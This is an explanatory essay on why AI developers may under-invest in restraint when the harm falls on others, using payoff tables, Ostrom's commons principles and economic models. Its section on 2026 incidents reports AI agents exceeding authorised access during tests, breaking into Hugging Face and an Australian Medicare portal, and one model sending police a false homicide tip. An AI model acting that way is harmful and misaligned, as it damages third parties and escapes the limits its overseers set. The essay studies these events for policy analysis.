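# Cooperation among AI developers when the harm falls on others

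## What is an asymmetric externality between AI developers?

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person or company that chose the action causing it. The usual example is a factory that empties its waste into a river. The waste harms people downstream who drink the water, but the damage does not appear in the factory's accounts. Alfred Marshall brought the idea into economics in the 1890s, and Arthur Pigou, who argued for taxing such damage, made it well known in the 1920s.

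AI developers, the companies that train AI systems and release them to customers, produce externalities too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, gives the example of a system that lets people make intimate images of others without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the example of software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. If the software is biased, it harms defendants, who did not buy it. Both works conclude that companies may spend too little on preventing such harm.

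An externality is asymmetric when the developer that causes the harm bears none of it, or far less than others do, such as customers, members of the public or rival developers. Suppose a large developer releases a capable model with weak security, and criminals use it to break into the computers of a small company that makes medical transcription software. The small company is harmed, but none of its products could harm the large developer in the same way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues more generally that a company's own strong security gives it limited protection if competitors deploy vulnerable systems.

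The harm at issue here excludes losses that work through the market, such as lost sales. A developer that wins customers with a better product leaves its rivals worse off, but the customers gain, and economists treat such losses as a separate category.

To work out whether developers in this position could agree to hold back, and whether they would keep to the agreement, we need a few ideas from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

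### Five terms

CORE Econ's *Social interactions and economic outcomes*, a textbook chapter, defines a *dominant strategy* as the one that gives a player the highest payoff whatever the others do. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) studies language models playing a simulated AI race, in which two companies choose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Against a Safe rival, a company earns 2.4 from Unsafe and 1.0 from Safe. Against an Unsafe rival, it earns 2.0 from Unsafe and 0.6 from Safe. Unsafe is therefore dominant within each round. At the end of the game, however, a company that often chose Unsafe may lose everything it has won. This is not an asymmetric externality, because the danger falls on the company that took the risk rather than on others.

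A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Two developers who both release models without outside testing are in a Nash equilibrium if either would lose by being the only one to test, even if both would prefer that everyone tested. The AI Safety Book's *Game Theory* chapter uses this to explain how AI races could continue even if all the parties agreed that the risk of catastrophe was high. An equilibrium can also exist where no strategy is dominant. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) contrasts AI races with the development of common AI platforms, where individual and collective interests mostly agree. A company may gain nothing by leaving a platform that everyone else uses, even if it would have been just as happy had they all picked another.

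A *social dilemma* is a situation in which people who each pursue their own ends get a worse result than they could have reached by acting together. Askell and her co-authors describe a race to the bottom on safety as a social dilemma. Each company cuts its safety work to gain speed, the others do the same, and they all finish in about the positions they would have had anyway, but with riskier systems.

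A *public good* is something that one person can use without leaving less for others. A published method for detecting dangerous behaviour in a model is a public good, since any number of developers can apply it. The problem with public goods is free riding, which means benefiting from what others provide without contributing. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes, each actor benefits when others invest in safety but prefers that others bear the costs.

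With a *common resource*, by contrast, each user leaves less for the rest, and keeping users out is hard. Fish stocks are the familiar example. Public trust in what people read online is a reasonable AI example, because many developers' products depend on it and large volumes of machine-written falsehoods reduce it. A developer that reduces this trust also has less of it to rely on, much as a fisher who overfishes reduces his own later catches. Under an asymmetric externality, the harm that comes back to the developer is weak or missing.

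### A small model

Each of *n* developers has one decision to make, whether to practise restraint. Restraint means any costly step that lowers the harm to others, such as slower development, a delayed release or stronger safeguards. Each developer earns *V* before costs and harms. Practising restraint costs a developer *c*, and each unrestrained developer inflicts harm *d* on each developer it affects.

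In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, a classic paper on either-or choices, Schelling (1973) calls the effect of my choice on your payoff the externality and its effect on my own payoff the "internality". So *d* measures the externality and *c* the internality.

Askell and colleagues list the costs that make *c* positive: data collection, testing, research into social effects, weaker performance, forgone lucrative products, and the loss of any first-mover advantage. They concede that this advantage may be small, because companies that enter a market late can learn from the front-runner. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) takes a much starker view, arguing that the first company to reach advanced capabilities may capture the entire market and that a company that holds back while its rivals accelerate will become obsolete. These views imply very different values of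 *c*, but the argument below requires only that *c* be positive.

It also treats *c* as fixed, which is a simplification. Delay probably costs more when rivals press on than when they wait too.

The tables below are for two developers, A and B, with *V* = 10, *c* = 2 and *d* = 5. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

**One-way harm.** A's choices harm B, and B's choices do not harm A.

| | B restrains | B does not |
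|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 8, 8 | 8, 10 |
| **A does not** | 10, 3 | 10, 5 |

A gets 8 with restraint and 10 without it, whatever B does. B has no reason of its own to practise restraint either, so when *d* is 5, both developers go unrestrained, and A ends with 10 and B with 5. Raising *d* to 9 lowers B's payoffs in the bottom row to −1 and 1 but doesn't change A's.

If A alone held back, the pair's total payoff would rise from 15 (10 for A and 5 for B) to 18 (8 for A and 10 for B), but A would be 2 worse off. No outcome in the table is better for both than the one they end up in, so A would need a payment, or something else of value, before it agreed to hold back. Schelling briefly mentions this structure, in which payoffs depend only on the choices of people "upstream", then sets it aside to study people who are all in the same position.

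**Mutual harm.** Each developer's choices harm the other but not itself.

| | B restrains | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| **A does not** | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by going ahead and 8 by holding back. If B goes ahead, A gets 5 by going ahead and 3 by holding back. A does better by going ahead whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so they both end up with 5 when they could both have had 8. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma. On Schelling's account, it arises when each person prefers to make the choice they would rather the other did not make, and the externality outweighs the internality. *Mixed Motive Settings*, part of an online course from the Cooperative AI Foundation, calls settings like this "mixed-motive" because the parties' interests partly overlap and partly conflict.

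The result does not depend on there being two developers. Suppose that *m* of the others are unrestrained and that each of them harms A. Then A's payoff is

- *V* − *md* if A goes ahead, and
- *V* − *c* − *md* if A practises restraint.

Restraint lowers A's payoff by *c*. A suffers *md*, the harm that others do to it, whether or not it shows restraint, and the harm that A does to others appears only in their payoffs. So while *c* is above zero, restraint is never A's best reply under mutual or one-way harm, however large *d* is. A large *d* does give the victims more reason to want an agreement.

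**Shared catastrophe.** Any developer can cause a disaster that destroys every developer's payoff, including its own. To keep the table simple, we leave out *d* and assume that the probability of disaster is *p* = 0.5 if at least one developer is unrestrained and zero otherwise. The payoffs are now averages over the outcomes with and without a disaster.

| | B restrains | B does not |
|---|---|---|
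| **A restrains** | 8, 8 | 4, 5 |
| **A does not** | 5, 4 | 5, 5 |

If B holds back, A gets 8 by holding back too and only 5 by going ahead, so holding back is A's best reply even if A doesn't care about B. If B goes ahead, the risk is there whatever A does, and holding back only lowers A's payoff from 5 to 4. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which neither does.

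The outcome depends heavily on how the risks combine. If each unrestrained developer added a separate 50% chance of disaster, the payoffs in the bottom-right cell would fall to 2.5 each, and A would do better to hold back even if B did not.

Restraint is the best reply to restraint when *V* − *c* is greater than (1 − *p*)*V*, which simplifies to *pV* > *c*. With these numbers, the risk has to exceed 20%. At 15%, A would go ahead because that would get it 8.5, compared with 8 for holding back. B's expected payoff would then drop from 8 to 6.8. So some of the harm is still external even when the disaster would ruin the developer that caused it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a much fuller version in which disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms in their model ignore all losses to the rest of society but can still have reason to slow down.

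Askell and colleagues make a similar distinction. They write that a safety failure affecting a large part of the population is not an externality from the company's perspective if it also harms the company or its customers, though the company may still give it too little weight.

### Two readings of "own payoffs unaffected"

The statement that a developer's choice in this position "leaves its own payoffs unaffected" is ambiguous. It can mean that the *harm* does not fall on the developer, although restraint would still lower its payoff, as in the tables for one-way and mutual harm, where *c* is 2. It can also mean that the *choice* makes no difference to the developer at all, so that *c* is 0.

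When *c* = 0 in the mutual-harm table, A gets 10 if B restrains and 5 if B does not, regardless of what A does. Restraining and not restraining are then both best replies, so all four cells are Nash equilibria. The same is true of one-way harm. Schelling treats this kind of indifference as a limiting case of the prisoner's dilemma and does not much mind whether the definition includes it.

The two readings differ greatly in practice. A developer might have to choose between two equally cheap ways of marking machine-written text, only one of which its rivals' filters can read. If the rivals asked it to use that one, it would probably agree, because it has nothing to lose and, as Askell and her co-authors point out, people who work at technology companies care how their products affect others. When *c* is zero, a little goodwill is enough to secure cooperation, but unfortunately a small incentive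 to refuse is enough to prevent it.

Delaying a profitable model by six months costs a developer more than marking text does, and most of the restraint that people ask of AI developers looks more like the delay. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020), which models the spread of cooperation on AI ethics and safety, reports that even small costs may leave cooperation short of what the problem requires. The case in which the harm stays with others and the cost *c* is above zero is therefore both difficult and more realistic.

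### What counts as a safety coalition

A safety coalition is a group of developers that agree to practise restraint together. Two companies that each test their models because their own customers insist on it are not a coalition, since neither is relying on the other. A group that signs a statement of principles but doesn't change its conduct isn't one either. A government may get the same conduct without a coalition by binding every developer to one limit, as a hockey league does when it makes helmets compulsory.

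Schelling uses "coalition" loosely, for everyone who makes the choice that goes against their separate interest, whether because of a contract, coercion or the golden rule. He also notes a stricter sense, in which a coalition is an organisation that can decide for its members. A safety coalition needs an agreement, but it does not need an organisation of that kind. Its members can still compete over everything the agreement does not cover.

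Under mutual harm, a member that quits such a group saves *c* at once, and the others' restraint still protects it if they carry on. A coalition is stable only if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. To be worthwhile for its members, it must also be large enough that the harm each one avoids outweighs *c*.

Developers in a coalition have reason to count the harm they do to one another, but not the harm they do to the public, which is not a member. When *d* is 1 instead of 5 in the mutual-harm table, the two developers get 9 each by going ahead and 8 each by holding back, so they have no reason to form a coalition, even if their systems do the public a thousand units of damage. With *d* at 5, they would want an agreement and the public would benefit from it, but only because the developers were also harming each other. Customers are somewhat better placed than the public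 because they can take their money elsewhere if they find out about the harm.

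## How does a developer's choice differ from that of a fisher, an irrigator or an emitter?

In his 1968 article "The Tragedy of the Commons", the ecologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to every herder. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the money it brings in, while all the herders share the loss of grass. Each herder therefore keeps adding cattle, and together they ruin the pasture.

A herder who adds a cow to a shared pasture bears part of the harm himself, because the cow leaves less grass for his other cattle. A fisher who overfishes also bears part of the harm.

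### A worked example

Suppose five users each choose a level of activity *x*, such as hours of fishing or the volume of AI services sold. Each user earns *bx* − *x*²/2, so each further unit of activity earns less than the one before. Each unit also causes a total harm of *h*. Let *b* be 10 and *h* be 6.

The next unit of activity earns *b* − *x*. A fisher bears a fifth of the harm he does, or 1.2 per unit, so he stops when the next unit earns 1.2, at *x* = 8.8. If the five fishers acted as one, they would count the whole harm, and each would stop at *x* = 4. A developer that bears none of the harm carries on until the next unit earns nothing, at *x* = 10.

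A developer may even gain from the harm. Suppose its software agents overload an online service that its rivals depend on, and some of the rivals' customers switch to the developer. If those customers are worth 1 per unit of activity, the developer chooses 11 units. The joint optimum is still 4 units, because the rivals lose as much as the developer gains from the switch.

The last column of the table gives each user's payoff when all five make the same choice and all the harm falls within the group.

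| | Harm borne by the user, per unit of its own activity | *x* | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five acting as one | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Fisher | 1.2 | 8.8 | −3.52 |
| Developer | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Developer that also wins customers | 0 | 11 | −16.5 |

A fisher who bears only a fifth of the harm is not very careful, and his choice is much closer to the developer's than to the joint optimum. The difference between fisher and developer grows when there are fewer users. With two fishers, each bears half the harm and chooses 7, while two developers that harm only each other still choose 10. A sole owner of the fishery chooses 4.

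If the harm falls on the public instead, each developer earns 50 at *x* = 10 and 32 at *x* = 4. Restraint would reduce the five developers' combined earnings by 90 and the harm to the public by 180, but the developers would not benefit from the reduction in harm.

### Irrigators and emitters

On an irrigation canal, farmers near the source (the "head end") take water first, and farmers at the tail end get what is left. A head-end farmer who takes too much loses no water himself. This is one-way harm, so the example above implies that he will choose 10 and leave the tail end dry.

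Many farmers do better than that. *Reformulating the Commons*, by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2000), describes Wai Fung Lam's analysis of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal, some run by farmers and others by government agencies. The farmers' systems did better on physical condition, water delivery in different seasons, and crops, after Lam allowed for differences in size and terrain. Farmers may have organised themselves where cooperation was easiest, which statistical controls can only partly correct for.

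Head-end farmers in Nepal had a reason to leave water for tail-end farmers because they needed their help to maintain the dams. Farmers traditionally built these dams from mud, trees and stones, which need frequent repair, and the head-end farmers could not easily do all the work alone. Tail-end farmers had a reason to help only if water reached them. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* page on Ostrom's award reports that the government and foreign donors replaced some of these dams with concrete and steel ones. The engineering was flawless, but many of the projects failed because the durable dams left head-end farmers no longer dependent on tail-end farmers' labour.

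The harm ran one way along the canal, but the head-end farmers needed something from the people they could harm. Criminals can use a large AI developer's model to break into a small medical software company's computers, but the developer needs nothing from that company. Unless somebody pays it to hold back, the developer is in the position of a head-end farmer with a concrete dam, who no longer needs the farmers downstream.

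Fishers also vary in how much they depend on a fishery. Ostrom contrasts local people who live off an inshore fishery with industrial firms that can take their boats elsewhere and may care more about this year's profit than about the fish stock.

Countries that emit greenhouse gases bear unequal shares of the harm too. Suppose the five users are emitters who bear 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the harm from every unit. They choose 7, 8.8, 9.1, 9.4 and 9.7. The total is 44, the same as for five equal fishers. An unequal split changes how much each user holds back but not the total. The total rises only if some of the harm falls outside the group, as when emissions harm people not yet born, and it reaches 50 when all of the harm does.

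Climate agreements are hard to reach even though every emitter suffers some of the damage. Ostrom, Burger and colleagues write in *Revisiting the Commons* that large resources that depend on international cooperation are among the most difficult to manage. Developers whose harm falls wholly on others have less reason to cooperate than emitters do.

### What sets AI developers apart

One difference that may help developers cooperate is that only a few companies train the most capable models. Many theorists expect small groups to cooperate more easily, but the field evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. Ostrom cites a study of 37 farmer-run irrigation systems with between 7 and 300 users, which found no link between the number of users and performance. Lam also found no link in systems with up to 475 irrigators. A study of forest groups found that small ones were worse at guarding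 their forests than medium-sized ones. Having few developers makes it easier for them all to meet, but it doesn't give them a reason to hold back if they bear none of the harm.

The other differences mostly make cooperation harder. Fishers who sell into a large market hardly affect one another's sales, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and can lose them by delaying a product.

Some AI releases are also irreversible, whereas a fish stock can often recover if the boats stop fishing in time. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them, and no later agreement will get the copies back. If a model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can still switch it off.

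Irreversibility matters because people tend to organise late. According to Ostrom, users of a resource are likely to organise only after they have seen substantial scarcity, and they may not adapt in time if conditions change quickly. AI developers who waited for clear evidence of harm could agree to stop publishing dangerous models, but those already published would stay in circulation. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, add that AI lets an organisation make changes in days that used to take months, while laws and working habits still take months or years to catch up.

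Farmers can walk along a canal and see whose gate is open. Developers can buy and test a rival's product, but the rival's training runs, internal use of its models and security precautions are much harder to see. A promise about what a company will release is therefore easier to check than one about what it will train.

Tail-end farmers can belong to the same water association as the farmers upstream, but the people an AI system harms usually take no part in negotiations between developers. Courts or customers may make the developer bear some of the cost of that harm, which would move its choice from 10 towards the fisher's 8.8.

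### Ostrom's design principles

Ostrom first hoped to find particular rules that successful groups shared, but the rules varied too much, as she recalls in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009). Her team counted 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about how users could harvest it. She then looked for broader regularities and arrived at eight "design principles" that long-lived institutions tend to follow and failed ones do not.

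The evidence for the principles is fairly good. Ostrom reports a review of more than 100 studies, two-thirds of which supported them. She thought some of the studies that found them inadequate had read them too rigidly. But these studies concern people who share a resource such as water, fish or forest, so the verdicts in the right-hand column below extend the principles to a different kind of problem.

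| Principle | Among fishers and irrigators | Among AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | People know who may use the resource and where it ends | Partly holds: the leading companies are easy to list, but published weights let in new users |
| 2. Rules fit local conditions, and costs match benefits | A farmer with more land gets more water and does more upkeep | Fails when the benefits of restraint go to outsiders |
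| 3. Those affected help to change the rules | Most users have a say | Fails for the public |
| 4. Monitoring | Users, or people answerable to them, watch the resource and each other | Partly holds: releases are visible, but training mostly is not |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Penalties start low and rise with repeated offences | Fails if the first breach is irreversible |
| 6. Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | Users can take a quarrel to a local forum | Could hold: companies could appoint an arbitrator |
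| 7. The right to organise | Governments let users make their own rules | Partly holds: competition law limits what rivals may agree |
| 8. Nested layers | Small groups work within larger ones | Could hold, if governments supply the upper layers |

Harm to the public causes the most trouble for the second principle. According to Ostrom, each user accepts new rules only if the gain over the old ones exceeds the combined costs of negotiating them, changing habits in the short term, and monitoring in the long term. In the worked example, if five developers harm only each other, moving from 10 to 4 raises each developer's payoff from −10 to 8, a gain of 18. They should be willing to negotiate if the three costs total less than 18. If they harm only the public, the same move lowers each developer's payoff by 18, even before the cost of negotiating.

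Ostrom explains that mild first penalties work on a canal because they show everyone that people notice cheating, without turning every offence into a major crime. A mild penalty is sensible when a farmer opens his gate an hour early, but it would be a poor response to a developer that published a model capable of helping people build weapons, because a heavier penalty next time would come too late. Graduated penalties could still work for developers' smaller breaches, such as a late safety report.

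Even a group that followed all eight principles might treat outsiders badly. A fishing village could manage its own stock well while pouring waste oil into the next village's harbour. Ostrom recognised this and wrote that when one group's activities affect others, outside authorities can help the groups settle the conflict or take a more active part in governing the resource. For AI, much therefore depends on the eighth principle.

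### Does AI development fit the commons metaphor?

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) argue in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* that a developer's choice does not differ from that of a fisher, an irrigator or an emitter. By "developer" they mean an individual employee rather than a company. In their example, an engineer discovers that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Fixing the tool may make it perform worse, and managers may ignore the engineer's complaint or threaten to find a replacement. Society wants ethical AI and the company wants profit, while the engineer wants ethical AI but cares more about keeping the job. The hiring tool harms minority applicants, whereas the people in Hardin's tragedy of the commons harm themselves by using up something they share.

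Strümke and colleagues also see a dilemma between companies, though they concede that ethical development is sometimes a commercial advantage. They would start with employees, giving them a binding professional code like that of doctors, because a company can't do unethical work if it can't find anyone willing to do it. This seems optimistic, because nearly every capable engineer would have to refuse, and each would be giving up a job that somebody else might take.

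*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) takes the opposite view of the metaphor. Its main example is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. The curl project ran a "bug bounty", which paid people for reporting security flaws. It closed the scheme in January 2026 because many plausible but unfounded AI-generated reports were taking up too much of its reviewers' time.

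Baltes and colleagues treat reviewers' time as the shared resource. It takes seconds to generate a report and far longer to check one, and in open-source projects the checkers are often volunteers. They also quote a software team whose six reviewers faced 30 proposed changes a day. Much of this evidence comes from online discussions in which people were already complaining about "AI slop", so it is better evidence of what the problem looks like than of how common it is.

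More accurate AI did not solve the problem. In October 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, reported that invented flaws had largely disappeared from the submissions. But accurate AI-assisted reports were still arriving in large numbers, and many ran to hundreds of lines. The security list for the Linux operating system had a similar problem because different people ran the same AI tools and reported the same bugs. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable".

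The metaphor fits the people who submit reports reasonably well. A programmer who wastes reviewers' time may wait longer for a review of their next contribution, although someone who only wants one payment won't care. The metaphor fits the companies that build the AI tools less well, because they can sell more as the number of reports grows, while the maintainers do the checking.

The maintainers could defend themselves because they decide what the project accepts. Baltes and colleagues apply each of Ostrom's principles to software projects. They propose, for example, that contributors should supply evidence that a bug is real and that maintainers should restrict people who repeatedly break the rules. They also want projects to measure the effects of these proposals. Projects can try them without the AI companies' consent, an option that someone whose face appears in a fake intimate image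 does not have.

AI companies do themselves draw on and damage one resource. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023) points out that developers train their models on public material such as Wikipedia, online discussions and free software. The models then add large amounts of text of uncertain quality to the same places, and people who get their answers from a model may stop contributing to the sites it learned from. Baltes and colleagues cite research in which repeated training on the output of earlier models caused irreversible defects in later ones.

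With training data, a developer resembles a fisher because it needs the resource it is spoiling. It still bears only part of the loss, which also falls on its rivals and on everyone who reads the internet. It can reduce its own part by keeping old data or buying new data. The commons metaphor therefore fits training data but not most harm to third parties, for which the canal is the better comparison.

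### When developers' agents meet

In the worked example, each unit of activity does the same harm whatever the other users do, but the harm from an AI agent (a system that acts on a user's behalf) can depend on what other systems do. Trivedi and colleagues imagine three competing reservation systems in San Francisco, each of which makes phantom bookings to make sure its users get a table. The restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants have empty tables, and hundreds of people can't get dinner, even though every system has done what its developer designed it to do.

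The restaurant story is invented, but Trivedi and colleagues also give examples from research on older, simpler software. Pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, and automated trading contributed to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. In a 2025 report on multi-agent risks, Hammond and co-authors divide such failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, all of which a developer could miss if it tests its agent alone.

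Agents can also bargain badly. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that separately developed systems may learn different ideas of an acceptable deal. Suppose two companies' agents are dividing a gain of 100. One has learned to offer 30 and the other rejects anything below 40, so both get nothing, although a split at either figure would have left both better off. Each may have done well in training, where it met agents like itself.

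Making each system faithful to its developer would not solve this. Torges compares the problem to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which both governments regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe and still came close to it. He also cites experiments in which one person offers another a share of some money, and both get nothing if the offer is refused. Western students offered 42–48% on average, while average offers in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Torges concedes that the evidence on bargaining between people from different cultures is weak. His warning that failed bargaining could lead to human extinction is much more speculative than the problem itself.

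Torges suggests that developers could train their systems to be compatible or build one system together. In his simple model there is no free riding once they have agreed, because a developer that abandons the common standard harms itself too. The difficulty is choosing the standard, since each developer may prefer a different one. He thinks today's developers have an advantage over the more capable AI systems that might negotiate later, because the developers don't yet know which standard would favour them.

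This situation is more hopeful than one-way harm, but only if the developers themselves are harmed when their agents clash. In the restaurant example, most of the harm falls on diners and restaurants. If making the systems compatible is expensive and the developers lose little by leaving them as they are, they will choose 10 again.

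## Does the developer that causes harm escape the cost?

Real developers bear some of the harm they do to others, because customers leave, victims sue and governments investigate. Let *s* be the share of the harm that the developer bears. In the earlier tables, *s* was 0 for one-way and mutual harm, and 0.2 for each of the five fishers.

A developer that does harm *H* to others expects to bear a share *s* of it, so restraint is in its interest when *sH* is greater than *c*, the cost of restraint. With a harm of 5 and a cost of 2, *s* has to exceed 0.4. If the harm were 100, *s* would only have to exceed 0.02. A developer can therefore escape most of the cost of a large harm and still have good reason to prevent it. But only a share of 1 leads to the right choice in every case, because the developer then holds back whenever the harm is greater than the cost of preventing it.

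### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026), a Vietnamese newspaper report on a later lawsuit, about 700 agents took part over two and a half days and reached five customer datasets.

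Hugging Face chose not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CNN that his company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish to fight long lawsuits against the largest AI developers. Instead, he asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to develop better defences. *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian account of the interview, adds that he would not reveal OpenAI's answer and said only that the talks were good.

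Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public-interest law group, did sue OpenAI in September, accusing it of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making". *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the group wants an injunction, a court order forbidding OpenAI to do such things again. An injunction could be expensive for OpenAI, but it would not compensate Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the suit "without merit", according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

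California's attorney general then sued OpenAI in November, describing the attack as one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab had found, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). As of early December 2026, no court appears to have awarded damages over the attack.

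OpenAI also lost time. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in tests. These decisions were restraint by OpenAI rather than harm coming back to it, but they suggest that the company had something to lose from another incident.

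Anthropic, a rival developer, checked its own tests after OpenAI's admission and disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes later incidents, including one in which an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, demanded documents from both companies. The day before, eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws.

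The best-documented case is smaller. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read some non-public files, though OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government still had to pay for a forensic investigation, a review of its procedures and the transfer of the portal's data to a newer site.

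OpenAI had noted the breach by 12 August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on released government emails, reports that nine more days passed before the prime minister's office heard about the breach. The government set up a taskforce, which ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* says would consider whether OpenAI had committed a crime. The affair also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

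OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney and told a parliamentary inquiry that the company's response "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI had by then notified more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents. It was spending over US$500,000 a day searching its records for more, using about 7,000 specialised processors. At that rate it would take 200 days to spend the $100 million that Delangue had asked for.

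We can infer from these costs that *s* is above zero, but not how far above. Most of the spending covers all the incidents together, and OpenAI also benefits from it, since understanding its agents' failures can help it build better ones. For the Medicare breach alone, OpenAI may have lost more than Australia did.

The costs also came only after people learned of the harm. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not reported it. California's suit alleges that OpenAI admitted more than 80 incidents to investigators but had made only 27 public. A developer that searches its records and reports what it finds may therefore face a higher *s* than one that doesn't look.

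### What customers will pay for

Customers can make a developer pay for some harm even when the law does not. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies one language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If the model gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. Tsoy assumes that the supplier loses nothing directly, because it is hard to hold a supplier responsible for a model that other firms have trained further and put to their own uses.

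The supplier first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each agency over the fee for using the model. Each agency can add its own safety training before deciding how much to sell. More training data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. For example, if the exponent in Tsoy's formula is 0.5, halving the number of accidents takes four times as much data.

In equilibrium, each agency aims for a certain level of safety and adds whatever the supplier's training doesn't provide. If an agency's target is 10 units and the supplier's training is worth 6 to it, the agency adds 4. If the supplier raises that to 7, the agency adds 3, and travellers are no safer. The supplier's extra spending reduces accidents only once its training is worth more than 10. Spending that much can be worthwhile if there are many agencies, because they all benefit from the same training.

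Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, but the supplier may spend too little. Suppose a safety measure costs the supplier 6 and saves ten agencies 1 each. The agencies save 10 in total, so the measure is worth taking. But if the supplier can bargain for only half of that saving in higher fees, it collects 5 and doesn't take the measure. The agencies would be willing to pay the full 6 between them, but each negotiates separately. The problem is worse when the supplier charges for each use instead of a flat subscription, because agencies then use the model less and there is less profit to share.

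So even a supplier that bears no accident costs has some reason to care about safety. But the travel agencies pay for safety only to avoid their own losses, and they have little reason to pay extra to protect an Australian health portal. Tsoy's main welfare calculation leaves out the harm to the traveller who got the bad advice, and the model excludes catastrophes. The agencies' demand for safety also wouldn't have helped Hugging Face or Medicare, since both breaches happened during OpenAI's own tests.

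### How far part of the cost restrains a firm

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that uses AI in its business and might suffer a breach as a result. The firm chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. Wider deployment makes the firm more productive, but also gives attackers more ways in and more to damage. When a breach costs the firm 1, it costs society 1 + *e*, because it also harms customers and business partners. The firm therefore bears a share *s* = 1/(1 + *e*) of the harm.

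Let *θ* be the capability of the AI, *μ* the firm's readiness to use it, and *λ* the severity of a breach. If *λθ* is above 1, so that spending on security is worthwhile, the firm deploys

- *θ* + *μ* + 1 − 2√(*λθ*).

A planner who controlled both deployment and security would put (1 + *e*)*λ* in place of *λ*. A regulator who could limit deployment but not control security would choose

- *θ* + *μ* + 1 − (2 + *e*)√(*λθ*).

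The table uses Choi's illustrative values, with *θ* and *μ* both set at 2. The values of *λ* reflect the average cost of a data breach in each industry, while those of *e* are only examples. The figures for *s* and the planner follow from the formulas. A firm with no security worries would choose 4.

| Industry | *λ* | *e* | *s* | Firm's choice | Planner's choice | Regulator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
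| Retail | 0.71 | 0.3 | 0.77 | 2.62 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| Industrial | 1.14 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Financial services | 1.25 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.84 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Healthcare | 2.00 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The firm's own losses restrain it a good deal. A healthcare firm deploys only a quarter as much AI as it would if breaches were harmless. Choi finds that in industries where breaches are very costly, a firm may even use less AI as it improves. This result depends on the assumption that firms give more capable systems wider access to their data, which better access controls could prevent.

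The financial firm bears half of the harm but still deploys more than three times as much AI as the planner would. The regulator allows less deployment than the planner would choose because it can't make the firm spend more on security, so it has to limit deployment instead.

The firm Choi describes suffers when attackers breach its own systems. A developer whose agents break into someone else's systems probably bears a smaller share of the harm, unless the law makes it bear more.

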